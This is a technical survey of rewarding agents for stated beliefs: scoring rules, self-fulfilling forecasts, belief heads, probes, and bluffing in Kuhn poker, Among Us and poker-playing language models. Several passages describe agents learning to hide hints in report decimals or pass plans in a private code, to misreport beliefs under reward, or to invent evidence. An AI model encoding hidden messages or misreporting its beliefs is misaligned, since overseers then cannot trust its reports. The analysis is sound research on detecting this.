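J = E[G − w · Σₜ (rₜ − yₜ)²]

where G is the reward from the game, rₜ is the report at step t and yₜ is the outcome it predicts. The average runs over all the games the policy might produce, so the agent can raise J by predicting better or by steering towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A supervised loss can also change how an agent plays, through a shared trunk, but it doesn't give a move credit for making the next prediction easy.

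Under some conditions the extra reward does no harm. Suppose the agent must state the probability r that its hidden card is playable before it moves, and nobody else sees the report. If the true probability is p and a move has expected reward V, the expected total is

V − w · [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The part in brackets is the same for every move, so the best move is still the one that was best without the report, and the best report is p, however large w is.

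An honest report still doesn't have to be the estimate the agent used to choose its move. An agent that plays any hinted card and works out the 0.75 separately also gets the highest possible total after a hint.

The timing of the report also matters. At p = 0.6, playing the card loses 0.2 on average but reveals the card. If the agent reports on the card after its move, the expected Brier penalty is 0 after playing and 0.24 after passing. Once w exceeds 0.2/0.24, or about 0.83, the agent does better by playing a card it should have kept.

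The agent may also learn to report dishonestly if a partner sees the report. Changing a report from 0.75 to 0.76 lowers the average reward by only 0.0001w, while a hint about the partner's own cards could gain a whole point. Training may then teach the agent to use the second decimal place to send such hints.

### Scoring a prediction about the agent's own move

A designer might instead ask the agent to predict whether its chosen move will succeed, but this lets the agent choose what it is scored on. Suppose it can play a card that succeeds with probability p = 0.7, for an expected reward of 3p − 2 = 0.1, or discard a card it fully knows, for a reward of 0. Playing has an expected Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while discarding has no penalty because its outcome is certain. With weight w on the penalty, the totals are 0.1 − 0.21w for playing and 0 for discarding, so the agent switches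 to the discard once w exceeds 0.1/0.21, about 0.48.

| Weight w | Total for playing at p = 0.7 | Total for discarding | Lowest p at which playing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.685 |
| 0.5 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.702 |
| 1 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.732 |
| 2 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.781 |

Any positive weight moves the threshold, though a small weight affects only cards close to 2/3. The agent's reports stay honest and its average Brier score improves even as its play gets worse, so a designer who monitored only calibration would not notice the worse play.

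*Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) describes the same problem in experiments on people. A subject answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that the answer was right. A subject who is unsure which answer is correct, but knows that one is certainly wrong, may do better by choosing the wrong one and stating a probability of zero. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the subject loses w times the squared error of the stated probability. If the subject's best guess has a 40% chance of being right, guessing and reporting 40% is worth 0.4 − 0.24w on average. The deliberate error is worth 0, so it is better when w exceeds about 1.67.

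### Which questions leave the choice alone

Pęski and Stewart ask when a researcher can avoid this. They call a question incentivizable if some payment scheme makes the honest report strictly best and never makes a worse action attractive, whatever the subject believes. A question is a function X(a, θ) of the action a and the hidden state θ, and the subject reports its expected value. If u(a, θ) is the payoff from the original decision, a sufficient condition is that X has the form

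X(a, θ) = γ(a) · [u(a, θ) + d(θ)] + κ(a)

Here d can depend on the state but not on the action, and γ and κ are constants for each action, with γ never zero. The condition also covers questions without the u term. Pęski and Stewart call questions that meet the condition aligned with the payoff. They include any question about the hidden state alone, the expected payoff of the chosen action, and the expected regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is expected to do than the best action in hindsight.

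For a question about the expected payoff, the scheme pays

u · (r − L) − r²/2

where L is a number below every possible payoff. If the chosen action has expected payoff m, the best report is r = m, and the expected payment is then m²/2 − Lm. This rises with m because m is always above L, so the subject still wants the action with the highest expected payoff.

In the card game, the question of whether a play will succeed is aligned, because a play succeeds exactly when (u + 2)/3 equals 1. The agent can state its probability of success, and the program can convert it into an expected payoff and apply the formula. With L = −3, playing at p = 0.7 is worth 0.305, playing at p = 0.6 is worth −0.58, and discarding is worth 0. The threshold is back at 2/3. Adding a plain Brier penalty caused the problem in the table above, and using a different reward for the same question removes it.

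Other questions can't be rescued like this. Pęski and Stewart call two actions adjacent if some belief makes both of them optimal and no others. They prove that an incentivizable question must be aligned on every adjacent pair, and how restrictive this is depends on the decision:

- On a multiple-choice question with at least four options, every pair of answers is adjacent, and (given some independence among the payoffs) only aligned questions work. "Was your answer right?" is aligned if only the right answer earns anything. It stops being aligned if near misses earn half the reward.
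- When the subject guesses a number and loses more the further off the guess is, only neighbouring guesses are adjacent. Alignment on each neighbouring pair is then enough, but the natural question of whether the guess is within some distance of the truth still fails.
- On a test that pays for each correct answer, a researcher can ask how much the subject's score improved between the two halves, but not how likely it is to exceed a pass mark.

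These restrictions apply when the subject reports a single number. Ordinary scoring rules are enough if the researcher can ask for the whole probability distribution over the hidden state. Pęski and Stewart avoid asking for it mainly because that would burden human subjects. A network can easily output a whole distribution, which favours asking about the hidden hand rather than the move. However, Pęski and Stewart's model covers only one decision, and a designer who asks at every turn must also consider how a move changes later questions.

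### Stakes, hedging and the effect of asking

The arguments so far assume that the agent cares only about its average total. People often don't. Suppose a person has played the card, stands to gain 1 or lose 2, and must now report the probability that it is playable. A low report works as insurance, because it scores well exactly when the play fails. If U is the person's utility for money, the best report satisfies

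r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × U′(total after success) / U′(total after failure)

For a risk-averse person, an extra unit is worth less after a success, so the ratio on the right is below 1. With U(x) = −e^(−0.2x) and only a small payment for the report, the ratio is about 0.55, and the person reports 0.56 when p is 0.7. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) studies how proper scoring rules perform when people have such stakes in the outcome or can hedge. Pęski and Stewart cite an experiment by Blanco and colleagues (2010), who found that in some problems people paid for both a game choice and a stated belief used one to insure against losses on the other.

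Economists usually respond by randomly picking either the choice or the report to pay for, and by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. An agent trained to maximize its average total reward has a constant U′, so it reports 0.7 without these precautions. It would need them if the designer instead rewarded a nonlinear function of the total, such as whether it passed a target.

Merely asking people to guess what others will do can also change how they play. Croson found in 2000 that people who had to guess contributed less to a shared pot, which is closer to how game theory expects selfish players to behave. Gächter and Renner reported in 2010 that people paid for accurate guesses contributed more. Because the results go in opposite directions, an experimenter can't simply correct for the effect.

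Something similar happens in language models. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked three vision-language models to write down, before each action, which answers were still possible. This raised their success rate without any training, by 3.8 percentage points on average across nine model-benchmark combinations and by 11.6 points in one of them. The written belief becomes part of the text that the model reads when it chooses an action.

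### Predictions that change their own outcome

A rewarded report can also influence the event it predicts. Suppose an agent reports the probability r that its team will complete the red stack, and its partner reads the report and gives red more priority when r is higher. If the true probability is then 0.3 + 0.5r, the only accurate report is r = 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

With q = 0.3 + 0.5r, the expected Brier penalty is

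(r − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.30 − 0.10r

The accurate report of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. A report of 1 has an expected squared error of only 0.20, although the stack is then completed just 80% of the time. Exaggerating adds some error, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the error by more. Oesterheld and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for predictions that influence their own outcomes, the report with the best expected score is generally inaccurate.

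Training the same output as a supervised head would give a different result. If the report is 0.9, the team completes the stack 75% of the time, so the supervised gradient lowers the report until it settles at 0.6. In this case, the supervised head ends up accurate and the rewarded agent does not, even with the same scoring rule and unlimited data.

### Language models rewarded for forecasts

In the simplest case, a language model is trained only to forecast. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give a model only information from before an event, ask for a probability, and use a proper scoring rule as the reward once the event has resolved. An earlier paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), describes models trained on about 100,000 true-or-false questions, most of them synthetic. The best system, an ensemble of seven training runs,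 reached a Brier score of 0.190 and earned a 10% return in simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket. The profit is evidence that the forecasts contained information the market price lacked, but not evidence about a link between reports and actions, because these models learned only to report.

In theory, this reward should produce calibrated forecasts. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) finds that in practice it makes calibration worse, and gives two reasons. The study tested forecasts of a team's chance of winning an American football game in progress, using the betting market as a reference.

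One reason is that a single result is a noisy target. If a team's true chance of winning is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 beats a forecast of 0.6 by 0.07 in squared error when the team wins and trails it by 0.13 when the team loses. The better forecast is ahead by only 0.01 on average and scores worse in 30% of games. A supervised head is trained on the same noisy results, but its gradient gives the size and direction of each error directly, while reinforcement learning has to estimate them by comparing sampled forecasts. Singh, Reddy and Chopra replace the single result with the fraction of past teams in a similar position that went on to win. If that fraction is 0.7, the forecast of 0.7 always scores better than the forecast of 0.6.

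The other reason concerns the reasoning that a model writes before its forecast. A policy gradient makes all the text of a well-scored response more likely, including reasoning that had nothing to do with the score, and the reasoning deteriorates. A gradient mask prevents this by updating the model only on the forecast. With the mask, the forecast still follows from the reasoning, a link that ordinary training had weakened. Asking for the forecast with no reasoning also avoids the problem, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained that way matched the betting market's calibration. It was better calibrated than a frontier model without this training but had the same Brier score. The work bears on whether the written reasoning leads to the report, but it doesn't test whether the report leads to action, because no later action depends on the report.

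*Beyond Binary Rewards* deals with models that give an answer together with a numerical confidence in it. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalise guessing, and it often damages calibration. The paper's method, called RLCR, adds a Brier score for the stated confidence. The model chooses the answer and so chooses what it is scored on, which is the situation that went wrong in the card game. Here it is harmless at moderate weights. An answer with probability p of being right, reported honestly, is worth

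p − w · p(1 − p)

For any w up to 1, the expected reward never falls as p rises, so the most likely answer is always best. At w = 1 the expected reward equals p², and the reward is twice the payment in Pęski and Stewart's scheme with L = 0. The card player differs because discarding guarantees a payoff of 0, and the reward for playing is barely higher. The paper's claims are about accuracy and calibration, and a model could improve on both without its confidence affecting its answer.

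### Training a belief model with a policy

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits a language-model agent into two models. After each observation, a belief model rewrites a list of short claims about the world, such as where a key is, and marks each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". A policy model then uses the goal, the list and the latest observation to choose an action. Reinforcement learning trains both models together on text-adventure games.

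The policy's reward is 1 for completing the task. The belief model's reward, provided the format is valid, is the average of four parts:

- whether the list takes in new observations and drops claims they contradict, as judged by another language model;
- whether the claims match the true state, with half credit for a true claim whose certainty label is wrong;
- how evenly the claims are spread over the seven labels;
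- whether the policy completes the task, with less credit for beliefs written later in the game.

This isn't a proper scoring rule, because an agent that had seen everything relevant should mark every claim "confirmed" but would then score zero for the spread of its labels. Sin and colleagues also object to a judge that knows the true state. If an object is equally likely to be in two places, such a judge rewards a claim that names the right one, even though the evidence doesn't support it.

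The table gives average success rates over three kinds of game, for agents built on models with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Version | 3B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief model rewarded only for task success | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Belief model not trained alongside the policy | 51.3% | 56.7% |
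| Single policy that reads the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |

Most of the drop to 60.8% seems to come from removing the rewards for format and varied labels, rather than the rewards for accurate beliefs. When Singh, Khan and colleagues removed only the two judged rewards from the 4B system, it still reached 75.3%.

The calibration results are weaker than the paper claims. The Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game, which is still worse than the 0.25 that chance would give. The paper incorrectly describes it as below 0.25. Part of the problem is how the calculation converts words to numbers. It treats "unknown" as a confident denial, with a probability of about 0, even though the word means "no evidence" and more than half of the claims with that label were true.

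The agent's design provides some evidence of a link from belief to action. The policy doesn't receive the history, so any information it has about earlier events must come from the list. Performance also drops when only two labels are used, which suggests that the finer distinctions matter. But each row of the table is a separately trained system, and none of these comparisons changes a label in a trained agent to see whether its action changes. Rewarding task success also encourages the belief model to use whatever wording leads the policy to a good action. The prompt forbids plans and recommendations, but the belief model could still pass them to the policy in a private code.

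Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, reward changes in a belief that the agent never writes down. Their agent plays 20 Questions. After each answer, the program reads from the model's word probabilities how much probability b it gives to the secret word. The reward for turn t is

outcome reward + λ · max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0) − penalties

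with penalties for repeated questions, bad formatting and extra turns. Without the max, the changes would add up to log b at the end minus log b at the start, which is the log score of the final belief plus a constant. With it, the agent gains from every rise and loses nothing from a fall. If b goes from 0.1 to 0.4, back to 0.1 and up to 0.4 again, the plain sum is 1.39 and the clipped sum is 2.77. In principle this rewards questions that mislead the model and then correct it. Auzina and colleagues nevertheless found that clipping made training more stable, because large negative changes otherwise swamped the outcome reward. The weight matters too. The best value of λ was 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above.

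The method raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model to 33.7%, compared with 24.4% for training on outcomes alone. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 24.8% and 16.5%. To check that the signal was useful, Auzina and colleagues also had untrained and lightly trained models propose eight questions per turn, and asked whichever one raised b the most. Success rates went up at every model size. But they selected the questions using the secret word, which the agent doesn't know. The experiment therefore shows that questions that raise b tend to lead to success, but not whether the agent consults its own probabilities when it chooses a question. In the smaller model, b grew at about the same rate after training as before, although the success rate had more than doubled, which hints that success can improve without b growing faster.

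### Rewarding the belief or rewarding the action

Sin and colleagues measured the link from report to action more directly. Their agents look for evidence before committing to an answer. In one task, the agent lifts cups to find a hidden object, and before each action it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The simulator can compute the exact posterior, so the researchers can tell whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the line is correct, and whether the action fits it.

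The untrained models often acted inconsistently with the belief line they had just written. When the evidence was insufficient and the line named several possible answers, they still committed to one between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Training that rewarded the action reduced this to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The reward compares each action with what a planner would do given the exact posterior, and it does not depend on the belief line. For example, with two cups left, lifting either one scores about 0, while guessing scores −7.42 even if the guess is right.

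The researchers also tried rewarding the line itself. The table gives success rates for one 4-billion-parameter model. All three trained versions used the same smaller set of training examples and trained only on tasks of the first kind.

| Reward | Hidden-object and puzzle games | Unfamiliar visual puzzles | Simulated kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
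| Belief line only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Belief line and action | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

The agent rewarded only for its belief line did no better than the untrained model, and clearly worse in the kitchen. That version also lacked a filter that the others used to reject bad actions, which may explain part of the gap. When the reward covered both the belief line and the action, the belief line listed exactly the right set of possibilities on 56.9% of turns in the first group of games, up from 46.8% before training, but success was about the same as with the action reward alone. For this model, more accurate reports didn't produce better decisions.

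The agents trained on the action reward improved mainly by waiting for more evidence, and their belief lines weren't consistently more accurate than before. Training seems to have strengthened the connection between line and action more than it improved either one. Their agreement alone doesn't prove that the line causes the action, because the model's private reasoning comes before both and could produce both. Replacing "cups 2, 4" with "cup 4" in the line just before the agent acts would distinguish these explanations. If the line guides the action, the agent should stop searching and answer.

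## Can a belief head tell a bluff from a false belief?

An action that doesn't fit an agent's belief is a fault when the agent is searching for a hidden object, but it may be good play in a competitive game. Suppose an agent with a weak card bets as if the card were strong. It may be bluffing, with an accurate estimate of the hidden cards, or its estimate may be distorted, so that it overrates its chances. A head that reported the estimate behind the bet would give the correct probability for a bluff and an overoptimistic one for a distorted belief. But training on the true cards pushes a head towards the correct probability in both cases.

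### A jack in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through exactly. The deck contains a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and each player sees only their own card. The first player then bets one more chip or checks (declines to bet). If the first player bets, the opponent can fold, giving up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the opponent can also check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet, in which case the first player must call or fold.

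An optimal first player bets a jack with some probability a of at most 1/3, never bets a queen, and bets a king with probability 3a. When the player holds the jack, the opponent is equally likely to have the queen or the king. Betting or checking doesn't change the deal, so the correct probability of a queen is 1/2 either way.

Now take an opponent who holds the queen. Before the bet, it gives the jack a probability of 1/2. After the bet, the probability is

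(½ · a) / (½ · a + ½ · 3a) = 1/4

If the opponent calls, it wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average of −1. If it folds, it loses the one chip it has already put in, so calling and folding are equally good. The bet moves the opponent's belief away from the truth on this hand, but assigning a probability of 1/4 to a jack isn't an error, because one in four of the bets it faces when holding a queen comes from a player with a jack.

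Let x be the first player's estimate that the opponent has the queen, and c the probability that a queen calls. A king always calls. The expected result of betting the jack is

x(1 − 3c) − 2(1 − x)

Checking loses one chip whatever the opponent holds, so betting is better when x exceeds 1 / (3(1 − c)). An optimal opponent calls with a queen a third of the time, which puts the threshold at 1/2. An accurate estimate of x is also 1/2, so betting and checking are equally good, and the player's bluffing rate doesn't change its expected loss against this opponent.

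A player whose estimate is distorted to x = 0.8 would expect to lose only 0.4 chips by betting a jack, so it would bet every one. This would not lower its average winnings against the same opponent, so its reward would not correct the estimate. Its game log would show bets with jacks, as a bluffer's would.

### Heads that report 1/2 either way

A separate network trained on these games will output a probability of 1/2 that the opponent has the queen, because that is how often the opponent has it. The output will be the same whether the policy's own estimate is 0.5 or 0.8. Anyone who took this output for the policy's belief would conclude that every bet with a jack was a bluff by a player who knew the odds. The network that Sokota and colleagues trained to predict who holds each unseen card in dou dizhu has the same limitation.

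Putting the head on the policy's trunk may not make it reveal the policy's false beliefs. Suppose the trunk computes an estimate whose log-odds are always 1.39 too high, which turns 0.5 into 0.8. A read-only head trained on the dealt cards will learn to subtract 1.39 and report 0.5. In general, a proper scoring rule trains a head to undo any distortion it can. Co-training can make this worse by adding an accurate estimate to the trunk while the policy head keeps using the distorted one.

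A read-only head can reveal a distortion that destroys information. Suppose the trunk produces the same features for a jack as for a king, so the agent plays its jacks as if they were kings. If the two cards are equally common, the head's best prediction is 1/2 for an opposing queen, 1/4 for an opposing jack and 1/4 for an opposing king. When the agent holds the jack, this prediction gives a probability of 1/4 to an opposing jack, which is impossible. A separate network with access to the agent's card would give it zero.

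### Finding a distorted estimate

One remedy is to train the head only on situations in which the policy rarely bluffs, then apply it without further training to situations in which the policy often bluffs. If the trunk's estimate is distorted only in the second group, the head will not have learned to correct the distortion, and its output should be near 0.8. But an odd output could also mean that the head generalises badly, and the test would not detect a distortion present in every situation.

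The two groups must have different histories. Most policies compute their features before sampling an action at random, so a jack that the agent bets and a jack that it checks have identical features up to that point. Any head that reads those features must give the same report for both.

An intervention can measure the distortion, because it tests the estimate against the agent's choice rather than the true cards. The experimenter shifts the features towards "the opponent has the king" until the agent no longer prefers to bet, and records the size of the shift. Any shift takes an agent that starts at 0.5 below the threshold, while an agent that starts at 0.8 needs a shift of 1.39 in log-odds.

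| Measurement with a jack in hand | Accurate estimate (0.5) | Distorted estimate (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network's report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report of a head trained on all hands | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report of a head fitted where the agent rarely bluffs | 0.5 | About 0.8, if the distortion is specific to bluffing |
| Shift that makes checking better | Just above 0 | Just above 1.39 |

The easiest agent to test is one whose policy receives the estimate as an input, along with its own card and the bets, and has no other source of information about the opponent's card. The experimenter can then read the estimate and overwrite it. Training on reward must be able to change the estimate, or there will be no distortion to find, but the estimate may then also carry other information in a private code.

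Distorted estimates can be deliberate. Off-Belief Learning, for example, trains a Hanabi policy on a false assumption about how its partners chose their past actions.

### A head for the opponent's belief

An agent can also bet a jack because it misjudges how the opponent will react. Suppose its estimate of the opponent's card is correct, at 1/2, but it expects an opponent with a queen to call only 10% of the time. It then expects to lose 0.65 chips by betting and one by checking, so it bets. The bet is a bluff because the agent is right about the cards, but it rests on a false belief about the opponent. A head that predicts the hidden card can't detect that mistake. In the intervention test, this agent would need a shift of about 0.53 before it preferred to check. Even if it expected an opponent with a queen never to call, a shift of 0.69 would be enough. Needing a larger shift than that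 points to a distorted estimate of the cards, provided the agent values chips as the rules do.

A second-order head predicts what another player believes, such as the probability that the opponent assigns to the jack after a bet. Its training target is harder to obtain because the simulator stores the cards but not players' beliefs, and different opponents can form different beliefs from the same cards and bets. The table shows three opponents who hold a queen and face the same bet. The last column averages over opposing queens and kings, assuming that a king always calls.

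| How the opponent interprets a bet | Its probability for the jack | Its response with a queen | Average result of betting a jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first player never bluffs | 0 | Folds | −0.5 |
| One bet in four is a bluff | 0.25 | Calls a third of the time | −1 |
| Bets carry no information | 0.5 | Calls | −2 |

A head trained against the trusting opponent in the top row would learn the wrong target for the other two opponents. A head that predicts the opponent's card doesn't have this problem on the first player's turn, because the opponent has not yet acted and only the deal matters.

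The opponent's belief also depends on its own card. The first player never bets a queen, so an opponent who holds the king and sees a bet knows that the first player has the jack. From the first player's perspective, the probability the opponent assigns to the jack is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. The average, 0.625, matches neither belief, so a useful second-order head must predict a distribution over beliefs or give a separate answer for each card the opponent might hold.

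A designer can calculate the target by applying Bayes' rule to the players' policies, but that gives the belief of an ideal opponent. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) similarly has its deceivers treat other players as Bayesian observers who know the set of possible policies but not which one a player is following. The players don't calculate Bayesian updates, though the paper reports that the assumption works well as a model of them. In one of its examples, a player on the red team acts on having seen where a general is. The move gives the red player away only if the blue player knows that red could see the general.

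Another option is to copy the target from a belief head on the opponent's network. This tracks the actual opponent, but the opponent's policy may not use that head either. A third option is to predict whether the opponent will call. This isn't a belief, but the program can observe it, and the bluffer needs nothing more.

Some agents already contain second-order estimates. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has agents predict one another's beliefs in a game where a team knows which landmark is the target and an adversary must infer it from the team's movements. The team gets more reward by keeping the adversary uncertain. *MultiMind* (2025), an agent for the party game Werewolf, estimates how strongly each player suspects every other player, including the agent. A search program uses these estimates to choose what the agent says, so changing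 an estimate can change the statement. Neither design by itself shows whether an agent that makes a false statement has an accurate estimate of the facts.

### Accusations in a social deduction game

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used beliefs to train players of a simplified version of the video game *Among Us*. One player, the imposter, knows everyone's role and tries to kill the others, who are called crewmates. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the imposter. When someone reports a body, the players discuss it in plain English and then vote. Each player is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

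Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and reads off the probability of each vote. Sarkar and colleagues call these probabilities beliefs, and use them in two ways:

- **Listening.** A supervised loss, −log π(q | τ), trains the crewmate to give a high probability to the true imposter q, given its history τ.
- **Speaking.** The program adds up the living crewmates' probabilities for the true imposter and rewards the speaker for the change in this total since the last survey. If three crewmates go from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the speaker earns 0.4.

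The speaking reward depends on other players' beliefs, which the program takes directly from the listeners' own networks, so the reward reflects how these particular listeners interpret a message. But the speaker never has to predict those beliefs, and it has no second-order head that a researcher could inspect.

Without this training, the language models won less than 20% of games. The full method won twice as many games as reinforcement learning on game rewards alone. Most of that improvement came from the listening loss, with relatively little from the speaking reward. Sarkar and colleagues also trained new imposters to beat the crewmates and let both sides adapt over several rounds. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

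Training only on game rewards made the model's beliefs worse. Sarkar and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to identify imposters, but under this training it soon voted for every player with equal probability. They point out that a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win, so the result of a game is weak evidence of whether a single vote was correct.

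Sarkar and colleagues didn't test whether votes follow predictions, and in their design there is little to test, because the agent's predicted probability that a player is the imposter is also its probability of voting for that player. This creates a conflict between the two kinds of training. If the evidence gives Green a 0.6 probability of being the imposter and Red 0.4, the listening loss is lowest when the crewmate would vote for Green 60% of the time, but the crewmate would catch the imposter most often by voting for Green every time. The link between these probabilities and the rest of the agent's behaviour remains untested. Crewmates often name a suspect, but Sarkar and colleagues don't report how often the accusation matches the speaker's own survey answer.

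Reading beliefs from votes would also fail for the player most likely to bluff. The survey covers only crewmates. An imposter knows that it is the imposter but has reason to vote for someone else. If the program surveyed the imposter the same way, its answer would look like a false belief that an innocent player was guilty. A separate network would make the opposite error by attributing an accurate belief even to a confused player.

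Crewmates also make false statements, sometimes inventing evidence to persuade others to vote out the right player. Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether unsupported statements arise because small models recall information imprecisely or whether larger models would make them too. If imprecise recall is a cause, some of these statements are honest errors. The survey can't settle this because it covers only the imposter's identity. If a crewmate falsely claims to have seen Green leave a room, a researcher would need a head or probe for the crewmate's estimate of where Green was.

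### Poker-playing networks

None of the recent studies of poker-playing networks compares a belief head with an intervention on bluffing hands. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) addresses bluffing most directly. It trained two agents against each other at a simplified form of poker. DQN learns the value of each action from reward, and CFR repeatedly adjusts its strategy towards actions that would have done better. It then applied threshold-based and statistical rules to records of their games and concluded that both bluff. Such rules can show that an agent bets on weak hands, but not what it estimated when it did so.

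In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) instead examined the internal activations of a small transformer, which they had trained to fill in missing parts of more than two million records of six-player Texas Hold'em. The players were simple programs, each with its own randomly chosen tendency to bluff. A nonlinear probe identified the type of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a linear probe. The record includes the cards that determine the type, so this isn't a belief about anything hidden.

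A harder test was to predict the player's equity (its chance of winning) with the other players' cards removed from the record. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with equity estimates from simulations. They were best in the earliest layers, where the network has done little processing, so the two-layer probe may have calculated part of the answer from the visible cards. Under Kamel and colleagues' theory, editing a decoded belief should change the predicted action, but they report no such edits. The network also received no reward for winning, so any bluff it predicts is someone else's.

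The rummy policy in *IRumAI* learned from reward, but the probe for the opponent's hand learned from the true cards, so the probe would tend to correct a distorted estimate in the policy.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, combined probes with interventions to study three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in several games, including a larger version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. A linear probe predicted an opponent's card more accurately than the model did when asked. Whether a bet looks like a bluff can therefore depend on which estimate is used. If a model bets on a weak card after stating a wrong estimate, but the probe recovers a correct one, the bet looks like a mistake judged by the stated estimate and a bluff judged by the probe.

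Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract, and say that the model may not use it. They found one kind of distortion, in how the estimates change after each bet. To measure it, they queried the opponent's model for the probability that it would have made that bet with each possible card, and used these probabilities to calculate the change that Bayes' rule requires. The changes in the probed belief followed this calculation fairly closely at first. By the third turn, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the changes were generally too small.

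The intervention moved each model's features along the probe's direction for a higher opposing card. The test was whether the model's action probabilities then came closer to those it produced when the opponent really held such a card. For gpt-oss, this happened about half the time, no better than chance. The same method worked in around 70% of trials in a simpler game, where the models had to guess an opponent's strategy from its past moves.

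The poker result is weak evidence that gpt-oss ignores its estimate. An opponent with a higher card also bets differently, so the comparison games differed in both the visible history and the hidden card. An edit that changed only the estimate might not reproduce the model's behaviour in those games, even if the model used the estimate correctly. Sobotka and colleagues also pooled all hands, so the ordinary bets and folds could have masked a change in how often the models bluffed with weak cards.
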